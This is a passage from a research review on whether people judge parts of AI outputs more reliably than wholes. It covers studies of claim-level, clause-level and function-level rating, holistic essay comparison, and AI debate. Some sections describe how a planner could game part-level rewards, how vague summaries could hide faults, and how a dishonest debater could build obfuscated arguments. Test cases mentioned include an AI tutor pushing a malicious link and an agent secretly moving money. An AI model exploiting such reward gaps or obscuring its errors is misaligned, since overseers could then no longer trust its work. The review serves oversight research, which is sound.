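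In a second simulation, the robot chose among three types of grasp and then planned the hand's movement. Its success rate rose from 58% to 89% over 250 attempts, averaged over three runs. Its choices of grasp were good from the start because it matched each object's shape to earlier successful grasps. The choices got worse while the reward model was still poor and then recovered, so most of the improvement came from better execution.

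Pinsler and colleagues used a simulated rater that could compare a throw from the left with a throw from the right. This put both options on one scale, so they did not need separate comparisons of plans. The result supports the idea that comparisons across sub-tasks can teach a system which sub-task to choose. But each plan had only one step, so the experiments did not test a series of linked decisions. Because the rater was simulated, they also did not test what happens when a rater gets tired or misreads a question.

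Later work on robots still avoids human raters. *PIPER* (2024) calls collecting human preferences impractical and generates them automatically. It also updates its learning targets gradually, because the reward model keeps changing during training. The method succeeded more than half the time on difficult simulated tasks where most alternatives made little progress.

More recently, *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (2025) trained language-model agents on preferences between whole runs, groups of actions and single steps. Its training pairs compare sections of expert runs with deliberately worse versions, so it tests whether combining levels helps but not whether people can supply the comparisons that Hier-REGIME needs.

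## Do people judge parts more reliably and faster than wholes?

Yan and Lipton assume that raters can judge a short part reliably but not a whole essay or program, and they do not test this. Three experiments on text and code suggest that people do better when someone has divided the work into smaller pieces. Only the programming experiment showed that people were clearly faster, and none of the experiments asked people to choose between two versions of the same part.

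Three teams divided work by part rather than by aspect, but each gave people a different task. In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built a screen that lists the claims in two chatbot answers beside the answers. In *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) had people check summaries clause by clause. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked programmers to fix faulty programs, some of which a language model had reorganised into small functions.

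| Experiment | People | Task with the undivided work | Task with the divided work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 160 online participants | Choose the more helpful of two answers | Make the same choice with the claims listed |
| Krishna and colleagues | Professional freelancers, three per summary | Score the whole summary | Mark each clause as supported by the source or not |
| Wen and colleagues | 30 programmers | Repair the program | Repair the same program, divided into functions |

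### Claims in chatbot answers

The DxHF screen uses GPT-4 to split each sentence into claims with one piece of information each. For example, a sentence about an actor's career becomes four claims: he has acting roles, he has written two short films, he has directed two short films, and he is developing his first feature. The screen shows less relevant claims in lighter grey and draws lines between similar claims in the two answers. The full answers stay visible, so participants had more to look at than usual.

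Each participant compared five pairs of answers on this screen and five on a plain one. Participants picked the reference answer 66.3% of the time with the claims and 61.6% without them, a difference of about 38 choices out of 800. A gap this large would arise about 3% of the time if the claims made no difference. Among the 138 participants who were less than fully certain of their choices, the gain was 6.4 percentage points. Comparisons took 18 seconds longer on average with the claims.

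The reference answers came from a dataset in which earlier raters had chosen between whole answers in plain text. Participants therefore scored well by agreeing with those raters, who may have made mistakes. Random mistakes would hide some of the benefit. If the earlier raters picked the better answer 75% of the time, a participant who is right with probability a would agree with them with probability

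0.75a + 0.25(1 − a) = 0.25 + 0.5a

The two results would then correspond to true accuracies of 82.6% and 73.2%, a gap of 9.4 points instead of 4.7. But if the earlier raters shared a bias, such as favoring confident answers, participants who did not share it would score worse. The study also used only ten pairs of answers, so other questions might give a different result.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from dividing the text rather than from the shading and lines. In a follow-up, 36 participants each made three comparisons with the full screen, three without the lines and three without the shading. They picked the reference answer 72, 71 and 68 times out of 108, respectively, differences far too small to show which feature mattered. The follow-up did not test a list of claims that had neither shading nor lines.

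Shi and colleagues tested claims alone on simulated raters. A language model scored each answer for helpfulness, either as a whole or claim by claim, and a formula like Bradley–Terry turned the scores into choices with an adjustable amount of randomness. Scoring by claims was more accurate when the choices were very random, but its accuracy stopped improving as the choices became more consistent. The researchers attribute this to the simulation giving every claim equal weight, including the unimportant ones.

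The advantage under heavy randomness may partly be an artefact of how the scores are combined. The paper describes the score for an answer as an average over its claims, but the printed formula adds the claims up. At one setting, a lead of 0.2 points between two whole answers gives a 55% chance of choosing the better one. If ten claims each have that lead, the total lead is 2 points and the chance rises to 88%. If the simulation followed the formula, its raters became more accurate because the numbers were larger, and the result is weak evidence about whether claims are easier to judge.

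### Clauses in long summaries

Krishna and colleagues studied the narrower question of whether the source document supports everything in a summary. They first surveyed 162 papers on long summaries. Only 44 of these had people evaluate the summaries, and 37 of the 44 had them judge each summary as a whole. Just 12 reported how well the raters agreed.

Their own experiment used 120 summaries, averaging a little over 200 words, of science fiction stories and biomedical articles. Three raters scored each summary as a whole, on a scale from 1 to 100 for the stories and a five-point scale for the articles. Three other raters marked every clause as supported or unsupported, and the summary's score was the percentage of clauses that were supported.

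The clause-by-clause scores varied much less from rater to rater:

| Summaries | Standard deviation, whole-summary scores | Standard deviation, clause-by-clause scores |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, with less copying from the source | 11.7 | 9.3 |

Averaging seems to explain most of the low variation. In a summary of 20 clauses, one wrong answer about a clause moves the score by only 5 points, while a rater who judges the whole summary at once can be much further off. All three raters agreed on 82% of the clauses in the story summaries. If each rater makes independent mistakes with probability e, then (1 − e)³ + e³ = 0.82, so e is about 6.4%. Over 20 clauses, that error rate gives a standard deviation of about 5.5 points, close to the 6.8 in the table.

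The experiment probably overstates the advantage of judging parts over comparing whole outputs, because the whole-summary raters gave scores instead of choosing between summaries. A strict rater and a lenient one may rank the summaries in the same order and still differ by 20 points on each, but this difference doesn't matter when they choose between two summaries. The two groups also differed in training. For the stories, the whole-summary scores came from an earlier study, while the clause raters had first passed a test requiring them to classify at least 85% of clauses correctly.

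A narrower range of scores could also have reduced the standard deviation without improving the judgements, but correlations don't depend on the range, and they became more precise too. When Krishna and colleagues correlated the ratings of biomedical summaries with automatic measures of quality, the average uncertainty in the correlation was 0.15 for clause-by-clause scores and 0.35 for whole-summary scores. Both methods ranked the summarising systems in the same order.

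In a separate test with planted errors, raters took a median of 41 seconds to check a clause, and 116 seconds for each of the first five. At that pace, a 20-clause summary takes 14 to 20 minutes. Almost all the raters questioned also said they needed to read the entire source, which averages about 5,200 words for a story. Someone scoring the whole summary needs the same background but makes one judgement instead of 20, so working clause by clause almost certainly takes longer.

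Raters sped up considerably after the first fifth of a summary, once they knew the source. A developer who gave each clause to a different person would lose that gain in speed. Software that highlighted relevant passages in the source helped with the first few clauses but not overall. Raters took 48 seconds per clause and were right 92% of the time with highlights, compared with 41 seconds and 93% without.

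Checking only some of the clauses takes less work. When Krishna and colleagues kept a random half of the judgements, the order of the summaries still matched the full results closely, with a Kendall's τ between 0.78 and 0.89. Ignoring ties, 89% to 95% of pairs stayed in the same order. Some of that match is automatic, because the full results include the same half. The standard deviation between raters rose by 30–40%, about the 41% expected from averaging half as many independent judgements (a factor of √2). With 30% or fewer of the clauses, raters of the biomedical summaries disagreed more than those who had scored whole summaries.

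Judging smaller pieces did not make up for a lack of skill. In a trial of the clause task, workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, classified 62% of clauses correctly, where random guessing would get 50%. Freelancers with professional writing experience classified 90% correctly.

Factual support is also unusually easy to judge by parts, since a reader can usually check a clause against the source without rating the clauses around it. Krishna and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to coherence or to whether a summary covers the most important points.

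### Functions in programs

The programming study is the strongest evidence that dividing work helps people, because success was measured by tests. Wen and colleagues chose 30 competition problems that GPT-4 had failed to solve. They recruited 11 experts, including six medallists from national or international olympiads, and 19 non-experts who could solve medium-level problems but rarely hard ones. The two groups spent a total of 177 hours on the problems.

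A language model reorganised each faulty program into functions and described each function's purpose. Software then checked that the new version gave the same outputs as the old one on the test cases, to confirm that the reorganisation had not fixed the bugs.

| Programmers | Programs fully repaired, original version | Programs fully repaired, divided version |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 30.0% | 63.3% |
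| Experts | 56.7% | 90.0% |

Non-experts working on the divided programs did slightly better than experts working on the originals. Both groups were also faster with the divided programs. Non-experts took 12 minutes instead of 40 to reach an average of 68% of test cases passed, and experts worked 2.4 times as fast.

However, repairing a program takes more than judging it. The programmer has to understand the code, find the mistake and write a correction, and smaller functions could help with any of these steps. The descriptions may also have helped, separately from the division. We therefore cannot tell from these results how much better people would become at choosing between two programs.

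The study tested judgement directly, but with GPT-4 instead of people. When GPT-4 had to decide whether its own programs were correct, dividing the programs into parts raised its accuracy from 10.2% to 42.9% on one set of problems and from 26.7% to 62.5% on another. These gains are large, but they start from a very low base, and 42.9% is still below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Division helped very little with problems that took non-experts less than 25 minutes, but it helped a lot with those that took more than 40. This makes sense, since a programmer can hold a simple program in mind without help. But if the researchers sorted the problems by how long people took with the original programs, chance may exaggerate the pattern. A problem that took one person unusually long would probably take the next person less time, even without division.

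Where the language model divided the program also mattered. Wen and colleagues' method used five pairs of examples in which one division had helped people much more than the other, along with programmers' comments on why. It led to better and faster repairs than either GPT-4's ordinary way of dividing code or a mechanical rule that turned every loop and if-statement into its own function.

When people compared two divisions of a program without trying to repair it, they picked the more useful one 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing. GPT-4 was right 78.1% of the time after seeing examples from actual repairs. Developers should therefore have raters try different ways of dividing the work instead of asking them which one they like.

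Some of the useful divisions made faults in the plan easier to see. In one program, the functions `toggle_doors` and `toggle_single_door` made it obvious that the code treated each door separately, although in the problem the doors affected one another. In another, two functions each handled a special case, and programmers quickly noticed that a third case was missing. Someone who saw only one function at a time could easily have missed both mistakes. These programmers saw the parts and the plan together, which is more than a rater sees in a part-level comparison.

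### The case for comparing whole essays

Some researchers at exam boards, which have long experience of judging essays, argue against dividing the judgement. Holistic marking gives the whole essay a single mark, while analytic marking adds up separate marks. Yan and Lipton mention existing essay rubrics as a precedent for their approach, but rubrics often award marks for qualities such as structure or use of evidence, which divides the judgement by aspect instead of by part.

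Pollitt (2012), in *Comparative judgement for assessment*, proposes that examiners judge work holistically by comparing pieces with each other. His main objection to adding up many "micro-judgements" is that it tends to improve reliability at the expense of validity. Reliability means that repeated measurements agree, and validity means that they capture what the examiner cares about. An analytic mark scheme could produce very consistent marks and still miss what makes an essay good.

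Comparison also removes the effect of some examiners being stricter than others. Differences in strictness may be why the whole-summary scores in *LongEval* varied so much. Software estimates each essay's score from the examiners' choices using the Rasch model, which has the same form as the Bradley–Terry formula when applied to comparisons.

Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order*, tried this on 564 geography essays from an Advanced Subsidiary exam, which students normally take at about age 17. The essays discussed whether soft engineering is a better way to manage river floods than hard engineering. Twenty-three teachers and examiners compared whole essays, without dividing them by part or aspect. They had a short statement of what matters in geography but no mark scheme.

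Each judge made 150 comparisons, for a total of 3,450. That is only about 2% of the 158,766 possible pairs, but it was enough to order all the essays on one scale with a reliability of 0.97 out of 1. From the fourth round on, judges kept one essay from each pair for their next comparison, so they had only one new essay to read each time. However, the model assumes that one judgement does not influence the next, which is harder to ensure when the same essay appears twice in a row.

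Earlier studies had produced similar figures. Whitehouse and Pollitt report that Heldsinger and Humphry (2010) had 20 staff at an Australian school compare 30 stories by pupils aged six to twelve, with a reliability of 0.982. The resulting scores correlated at 0.921 with the marks of an experienced examiner who used a mark scheme. This is good evidence that comparing whole works can measure the same thing as careful marking, though a six-year-old's story is fairly easy to tell from a twelve-year-old's. In E-scape, a British project on assessing design and technology, 28 teachers compared portfolios with a reliability of 0.95 after one day's training.

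These results are the best evidence for comparing whole outputs. Suitable judges can apparently rank complex work consistently without a list of criteria if they make enough comparisons. But the reliability figures need careful interpretation, because they depend on how the software chooses the pairs.

### What a reliability of 0.97 means

The reliability coefficient estimates how much of the variation in scores reflects real differences between the essays:

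reliability = 1 − (SE / SD)²

SE is the typical uncertainty in one essay's score, and SD is the standard deviation of all the scores. In E-scape, SD was almost 4.5 times SE, so 1 − (SE/SD)² is about 0.95.

Adaptive comparison can raise this figure artificially. In the geography study, the software paired essays at random in the first round, then matched them by number of wins and later by estimated score, which avoids obvious comparisons that teach the researchers little. But an average essay may win its first three comparisons by luck and then face other highly rated essays, some of which were also lucky. If it wins half of those comparisons, its score stays high because its opponents are rated highly. With random pairing, it would win half its later comparisons against average essays, and its score would fall back towards the average. Adaptive pairing can therefore preserve lucky results,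 which increases the SD even if the essays don't differ in quality.

Tom Bramley of Cambridge Assessment, which runs exam boards, simulated the method in 2015 and concluded that the method overstated its own reliability. Vitello and Bramley later studied adaptive pairing in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement* (2017).

A rough calculation shows how well the geography judges would have to perform for 0.97 to be accurate:

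1. Each essay took part in about 12 comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a comparison adds at most 1/4 of a unit of statistical information about an essay's score, so 12 comparisons add at most 3. The SE is then at least 1/√3, or 0.58 points.
2. For a reliability of 0.97, the SD has to be at least 0.58/√0.03, or about 3.3 points.
3. If the scores follow a bell curve with that SD, a judge comparing two random essays picks the better one about 89% of the time.

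Teachers who know the subject well might manage this. But the exam board already knew that its markers' agreement on essay questions in this paper varied, so 89% seems high. The true reliability could be somewhat lower and still be good.

The number of readings also makes the comparison with ordinary marking unfair. An examiner usually marks an essay once, while these judges compared each one about 12 times. Averaging marks from several examiners would make them more reliable too. If one examiner's marks have a reliability of 0.6, the standard formula for averaging 12 independent marks gives

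(12 × 0.6) / (1 + 11 × 0.6) = 0.95

To find out whether comparison is better than marking, researchers would have to give both methods the same amount of the judges' time, and this also applies to training a language model. A developer who collects one comparison per pair of outputs should not expect the reliability that examiners achieve with 12 comparisons per essay.

The geography essays were also short, at most two pages. Whitehouse and Pollitt did not use the full 48-page exam booklets, and they note that examiners often complain about scrolling through even two or three pages on a screen. The essays were closer in length to one section of a long report than to the whole. The study supports judging a short essay as a whole, but it does not show that people could compare two forty-page reports equally well.

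### When dividing a judgement helps

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon studied the question more generally in 1975. Their decomposition principle is to break a hard question into easier ones, answer them separately and combine the answers. Shi and colleagues, who based their screen on this principle, say it often makes judgements more accurate, especially when people are very uncertain. The newer experiments fit this pattern, since DxHF helped more for participants who were less certain, and dividing programs helped most with hard problems.

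But dividing a judgement can also make it worse. Suppose an essay's value is the sum of six arguments, and a rater who scores them separately is typically off by 1 point on each. The typical error in the total is

√(6 × (1 + 5ρ))

where ρ is the correlation between the errors on any two arguments. If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the total is off by about 2.4 points, because some of the mistakes cancel out. If ρ is 0.2, it is off by 3.5 points. If the rater makes the same mistake every time, ρ is 1 and the total is off by 6 points.

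A rater who is typically off by 3 points when scoring the whole essay would therefore be more accurate scoring it in parts in the first case, and less accurate in the other two. Errors are likely to be correlated when a rater doesn't know the subject, since the same false belief may affect their judgement of several arguments. In *LongEval*, the errors on clauses seem to have been mostly independent, which helps to explain why the method worked so well.

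The rater or developer also has to combine the scores for the parts correctly. *LongEval* gives every clause equal weight, so an invented detail about a character's coat lowers the score as much as a wrong ending. Its clause scores still ranked the summarising systems in the same order as whole-summary scores, perhaps because systems that made many small mistakes also made more serious ones.

Language models may also judge work better when it is divided into parts. In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026) had models rate how much of people's work AI could do. Ratings built up from sub-tasks matched actual AI adoption slightly better than ratings of whole tasks did.

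### What nobody has tested here

For Yan and Lipton's purposes, the most useful experiment would give raters the same pairs of essays as complete essays, as matching arguments and as outlines. The experiments above cover only parts of this design. DxHF collected choices between whole answers, *LongEval* collected scores for clauses, and the programming study measured repairs. The geography judges compared only whole essays.

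None of these experiments asked people to compare plans as if every part were perfect. In the closest test, people compared two ways of dividing a program and did no better than chance. They were predicting which version would be easier to repair rather than which plan would produce the better program, so they might do better with outlines. But the programs were already written, whereas a rater giving idealised feedback has to imagine the missing parts.

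## When does judging by parts miss what matters?

Raters who look only at the parts can approve an essay or program that a careful reader of the whole would reject. Sometimes they see too little of the rest to judge a part. A helper function that rounds prices to the nearest pound looks harmless to a rater who doesn't know that the program works out customers' change. In other cases every part is good, but the plan combines them badly. Showing raters more context can fix the first problem, but the second remains until someone judges how the parts fit together, and comparing plans does this only some of the time.

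### When the sub-questions leave out the real question

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had an AI system divide up questions for people. They picked 191 questions on which GPT-5-mini was unsure, used some to tune their methods and reported results for the other 122. GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine sub-questions, answered them and rated its confidence in each answer. People had to answer the sub-questions where its confidence was below 0.8, and could correct the others. GPT-5-mini then combined the answers into a final one. The 59 participants were online workers with experience of evaluating AI models, not specialists in the subjects. The study is indirect evidence about part-level comparisons because participants answered questions rather than comparing outputs.

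| Type of question | Questions | Correct, people alone | Correct, with sub-questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY (long stories) | 16 | 6 (37.5%) | 10 (62.5%) |
| FACTS Search (facts to look up) | 20 | 9 (45%) | 11 (55%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) | 11 | 0 (0%) | 2 (18.2%) |
| BIG-Bench (mixed reasoning) | 46 | 13 (28.3%) | 12 (26.1%) |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 12 | 6 (50%) | 1 (8.3%) |
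| Three sets on spotting deception | 17 | 9 (52.9%) | 0 (0%) |

Both columns count the majority answer among up to three people. Dividing the questions lowered the number of correct answers from 43 to 36 out of 122.

Most of these changes are too small to rule out luck. If dividing a question made no difference, any result that changed would be as likely to get better as to get worse. Chance alone would then produce a net change of four on QuALITY at least one time in eight, and a net change of five on GPQA Diamond at least one time in sixteen. The GPQA questions also always listed the correct answer first, so the score for people alone could partly reflect a habit of picking the first option. The deception result is harder to explain by luck, because all nine changes were for the worse, and chance would produce a result that one-sided about once in 256 tries.

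The paper's introduction gives the change on deception as zero points, but in the detailed results, zero is the score itself. Participants had to decide whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split it into ten sub-questions about gardening, covering weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away. In another case, an AI agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, and the 14 sub-questions were about topics such as spreadsheet columns and checking payments. None of them was about whether the agent was acting suspiciously.

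Always answering "no" would have been right for the honest conversations, which made up about a third of the full deception sets, so getting all 17 wrong suggests that many of the combined answers never addressed the yes-or-no question. Participants could still see the original question on the screen, so they had some context. But in two of the three sets, GPT-5-mini was confident about at least 96% of its sub-questions, which left people almost nothing to answer.

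The improvements are also weaker evidence for judging by parts than they look. On QuALITY, only 0.5% of the sub-questions went to people, and the final score was the same as GPT-5-mini's score on its own. People contributed more on FACTS Search, where they received almost half of the sub-questions. The combined score was 55%, higher than both people alone and GPT-5-mini alone, which got 30%. Its questions often required several separate facts, which people could look up one at a time.

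The GPQA questions, by contrast, required weighing several pieces of expert evidence together, such as a molecule's symmetry and its test readings. On some of them, GPT-5-mini answered every sub-question with at least 90% confidence and used no human help, but still got the final answer wrong.

Comparing plans would probably have caught the gardening mistake. A rater who knows the task should prefer a list that includes the question of whether the tutor is pushing a link over a list of ten gardening questions. In some logic puzzles, GPT-5-mini translated each person's statement into symbols but left out the step of finding a solution that fits them all, which a rater could also notice. Comparing plans would have helped much less with the chemistry, because the sub-questions could be sensible even if the answers were wrong, and a rater giving idealised feedback would assume the answers were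 right.

### Faults spread over several places

Showing reviewers less at a time can also help them. For *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2019), di Biase and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with 28 software developers. They compared reviews of large code changes with reviews of the same changes split into coherent pieces, measuring defects found, false alarms, suggested improvements, reviewing time and how well the developers understood the reason for the change. Splitting the changes led to fewer false alarms, which is the effect they list among their contributions. Unrelated edits in the same change may have made correct code look suspicious.

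Fewer false alarms save time, but they don't show that reviewers caught more of the real faults. A rater who sees one function at a time is most likely to miss faults that involve two places in the code. Suppose one helper in the program that totals a shop's monthly sales returns amounts in pence, and the next treats them as pounds. Each function is correct by its own convention, but the totals come out a hundred times too high.

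A rater comparing two versions of either helper has no reason to object. The main function wouldn't reveal the fault either if it only passed a list called `amounts` from one helper to the other. The rater could see the fault if the plan also stated what each helper takes in and returns, including the units. Plan-level comparisons can therefore catch more when the plan is more detailed, but each added detail takes the rater time to read.

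### Good functions, too many tables

In the pence example, each helper is right only under its own assumption. A program can also go wrong when every function works exactly as described. In *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, Mai, Kaczér and colleagues (2025) give the example of an AI agent booking a restaurant for a group. Its program has three functions. The first asks one guest which restaurants they like, the second finds a restaurant that suits everybody, and the third books a table.

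The good version of the program asks every guest, finds a restaurant they all like and books one table. The bad version books a table at every restaurant each guest mentions, and only then looks for a common choice. If six guests each name three restaurants, it makes 18 bookings. Both versions use the same three functions, so feedback on the functions can't distinguish them. If a rater gives each function 1 point, both programs score 3.

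Mai and colleagues propose training a planner, an AI model that splits hard tasks into sub-tasks and combines the results. A second AI model, about as capable as a person and trained on people's judgements, carries out each sub-task and scores the result. A rule-based checker then tests whether the complete solution is correct. The planner's reward is the checker's score plus the sum of the sub-task scores.

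Nothing in this reward directly penalises the extra bookings. A checker that only looked for a booking at a restaurant everyone likes would also pass the bad program, since that restaurant is among the 18. Adding up the parts' scores may also lead the planner to create more parts than it needs, because six easy functions at 1 point each earn more than three.

The proposal therefore depends on what Mai and colleagues call the part-to-complete generalisation hypothesis: a model trained on feedback about parts will learn to combine them in ways people would also approve of. They suspect that the model will learn the intention behind the feedback. For example, an agent that has learned not to waste people's money in one function might avoid wasting it in the main program too. They expect the hypothesis to hold to some extent, which they say researchers need to measure.

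They also argue that loopholes would be hard for a planner to exploit, because the planner would have to satisfy the requirements on many parts at once. Their own example weakens this argument. The bad program meets every requirement on its functions, and none of those requirements limits how often the program may call `book_table`.

To measure the effect, they suggest having non-experts give feedback on the parts of a risky specialist task and then evaluating the complete result, but they don't report doing this experiment. *Scalable Oversight by Learning to Decompose Tasks*, an undated project page on training a model to divide tasks, still lists generalisation from parts to wholes as one of its central questions.

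Comparing the plans would settle the restaurant case easily, because the main function is only a few lines long and a programmer who saw the booking inside the loop would choose the other version. But Mai and colleagues address tasks whose complete solutions are too hard for a person to judge, and the main function of such a program may be hard to judge too. Yan and Lipton avoid this difficulty by assuming that the plan is short enough for raters to compare reliably.

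### Three proposed remedies

Mai and colleagues offer three ways to make good combinations more likely. They test none of them.

The first is to restrict how the planner may combine the parts, for instance by allowing only a fixed sequence of steps. They note that the bad restaurant program has one loop inside another, so a ban on nested loops would have ruled it out. It would not rule out this one:

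```
for guest in guests:
    book_table(identify_overlap(ask_preference(guest)))
```

This version has a single loop and uses the same three functions. It finds a restaurant that suits one guest, books it and moves on to the next guest, so six guests end up with six tables. The ban would also exclude useful programs, such as one that finds duplicate sales by comparing every record with every other. A rule that targets the harm directly, such as a limit of one booking per dinner, would work better, but the developer has to anticipate the harm.

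Their second remedy is to make the sub-tasks about as complex as a person can understand. Very simple sub-tasks leave most of the logic in the main program, where nobody judges it. If one larger function found the common restaurant and booked it, the rater judging that function would see when the booking happens. But larger parts take longer to read, which is the problem dividing the work was meant to solve.

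The third is to have the human-level model judge a summary of the whole solution. The summary would reveal the problem if it said that the program books every restaurant any guest likes. But it could instead say that the program collects preferences, makes reservations and finds a restaurant for everyone, which is just as true of the bad program and hides the fault. Training on approval of summaries could therefore reward vague ones, much as a rater who sees only a clean log rewards a system for hiding its errors. Mai and colleagues accept that the judgements would be imperfect and hope that the planner would learn the true intention anyway.

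### Arguments that contradict one another

Essays can fail in a similar way. Suppose a writer defends a £4 charge for driving into a city centre. In one argument, the writer claims the charge will halve traffic, from 40,000 cars a day to 20,000. In another, the writer claims it will raise £40 million a year, which assumes 40,000 cars a day on 250 days. Each argument is sound if its assumption holds, but the assumptions can't both be true. If traffic halves, the charge will raise only £20 million a year.

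Part-level comparisons can encourage this contradiction. A rater who reads only the argument about revenue may well prefer the draft with the £40 million figure to the one with £20 million. The goal-reaching bonus wouldn't prevent this, because both drafts include the planned argument.

A rater who had just read the argument about traffic would prefer the £20 million draft. In that sense the contradiction comes from missing context, but reading the earlier arguments uses up much of the time saved by judging each part separately.

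A rater may not see the contradiction in the outline either. "The charge will halve traffic" and "the charge will raise £40 million" look compatible, and a rater who imagines each argument written perfectly has no reason to suspect a conflict. The conflict would be obvious if the second point read "the charge will raise £40 million at today's traffic levels". Developers could require every point in an outline to state its assumptions, just as a function's specification states its inputs.

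Another option is to show raters two arguments at a time and ask whether they conflict. An essay with six arguments has 15 pairs. At 250 words per argument, a rater would read 7,500 words to check every pair, five times the length of the essay. A 10,000-word report with 40 sections of that length has 780 pairs, or 390,000 words of reading. Software could pick out the pairs most likely to conflict, but it would have to be good at recognising hidden assumptions.

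Even checking every pair of claims would miss some contradictions. An essay might claim that the charge will raise £20 million a year, that it will pay for all the new buses, and that the buses will cost £35 million a year. Any two of these claims can be true together, but all three can't.

### An error nobody can find

In the cases so far, the fault was easy to see once a rater looked at the right things together. But in a long argument, even an expert who knows something is wrong may not be able to find the fault.

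This problem came up in research on AI debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a human judge decides who wins. In one form of debate, the first system divides its argument into smaller claims. The second picks the claim it thinks is false, and the first divides that claim again. They continue until the disputed claim is simple enough for the judge to check. For a large code change, the judge might only have to check which version of a library the program uses.

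*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a weakness in this method. A dishonest debater can divide its argument so that one claim is false but neither side can tell which. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Barnes reported the problem in 2020, and it has arisen in practice, including when people debated physics problems.

Their example uses prime numbers. A quick mathematical test can show that a number is not prime without finding its divisors. Suppose a debater insists that such a number is prime, splits the possible divisors into ten ranges, and claims that no range contains an actual divisor. If the number is 8,051, the opponent can soon point to the range that contains 83, because 83 × 97 = 8,051. If the number is the product of two huge primes, nobody knows an efficient way to find them, so the opponent knows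 that at least one claim is false but can't say which.

If the first debater divides the chosen range into ten again, and then once more, there are 1,000 small ranges, and perhaps only one contains the mistake. An opponent who has to guess at every stage finds it once in 1,000 debates. In the other 999, the judge checks a true claim.

The judge can't reject arguments just for being long, because many correct ones are long. Being confident about each step doesn't help much either. If an argument needs 100 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The judge could reasonably approve every step of an argument that is probably faulty.

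Comparing plans does little to expose the false claim, because "Check every range, and if none contains a divisor, the number is prime" is a valid plan. A rater giving idealised feedback would approve it, since a perfect system would carry out the checks and find the divisor. Current feedback is more useful. A rater who knows the system can't search ranges that large should doubt its claims to have done so, even without knowing which claim is false.

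### Betting on the steps

Brown-Cohen and colleagues turn this kind of doubt into a new set of rules, called prover-estimator debate:

1. One AI system, the prover, gives an answer and divides its argument into a few claims.
2. A second system, the estimator, gives the probability that each claim is true.
3. The prover picks a claim and bets that the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
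4. The prover divides that claim into smaller ones, and the process repeats. In the last round, human judgement settles the bet.

In the earlier rounds, each bet is about whether the estimator's new probabilities agree with its previous one. The prover gains whatever points the estimator loses, and vice versa.

A single round with ten claims shows why this helps. Suppose one claim is false and neither system knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. If the prover bets that this is too low for one of them, it gains 0.1 points when the claim is true and loses 0.9 when the claim is false. Its average gain is

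0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

If all ten claims are true and the prover can establish each of them, it wins 0.1 points on the same bet every time. The judge can therefore tell a sound argument from an obfuscated one by the prover's average winnings, and the estimator never has to locate the false claim.

The method guarantees that an honest prover can win only under two conditions. The prover has to know the right answer to every claim it makes, and the argument has to be stable, meaning that small doubts about the claims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure stability with a number ρ (rho). If each claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then

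chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

In one example, two thirds of the studies of a drug, say 200 out of 300, find that it works. That majority disappears only if at least 50 of the 200 are wrong. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, two are wrong on average. The chance that 50 or more are wrong is then at most 2/50, or 4%, even if the errors tend to occur together. This limit is four times the chance that any one study is wrong, so ρ is 4.

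For a chain of 100 steps that all have to be right, ρ is 100. If the estimator assumes that exactly one step is wrong, it can give each step a 99% chance of being right and still give the conclusion a 0% chance. An honest prover would win only 0.01 points for showing that a particular step was sound. The method therefore tends to reject such chains even when they are correct, because it can't distinguish them from false ones.

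Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety. The protection against false arguments does not require stability. They prove that, for any prover, some estimator can keep the prover's average winnings low without using vastly more computing power than the prover. This result holds on average over many questions, so it does not guarantee the right verdict in every debate.

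The bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims in each round. This factor is about 33,000 for five claims and more than a billion for ten, so the prover has to split its argument into only a few claims per round. The proof also shows only that a good estimator exists. It constructs one by a procedure that needs the right answers and that nobody could run in practice, so developers would still have to find one by training.

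The work is entirely theoretical so far. The July 2026 version also corrects a mistake in the main theorem caused by how an earlier version defined stability. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) still describes the guarantee as depending on stability. It adds that even debaters who answer honestly and keep to the task can disclose information through the transcript that they shouldn't. A judge who checked only whether each answer was true could miss this too.

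The guarantee often doesn't apply to software, because one faulty helper function can break a whole program. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the prover could supply many tests that are convincing together, even if no single test is. For mathematical claims, they suggest proofs that a computer can check.

Raters who compare essay plans could at least favour arguments that still hold if one part is wrong. Suppose one outline has three steps that must all be right, and another has three independent reasons, any two of which are enough. If each step or reason has a 90% chance of being right, the first outline succeeds 73% of the time and the second 97%. A rater can see this difference in structure from the outlines alone. But if the rater is told to imagine every part written perfectly, both outlines always succeed, and the rater has no reason to choose the safer one.

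## What happened when language models were trained or graded by parts?

In 2021, OpenAI trained GPT-3 to summarise whole novels with the help of raters who had not read them. Researchers have since scored single sentences, paragraphs and requirements, increasingly using AI models instead of human raters. Most of these studies fix the plan in advance, so they test feedback on the parts more than feedback on both the plan and the parts.

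### A tree of summaries

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) had a model summarise books, mostly fiction, averaging over 100,000 words each. Software cut each book into passages, and the model summarised each one. The software then joined neighbouring summaries for the model to summarise, and this repeated until one summary was left.

| Level | What the model reads | Summaries per book | Maximum length in tokens |
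|---|---|---|---|
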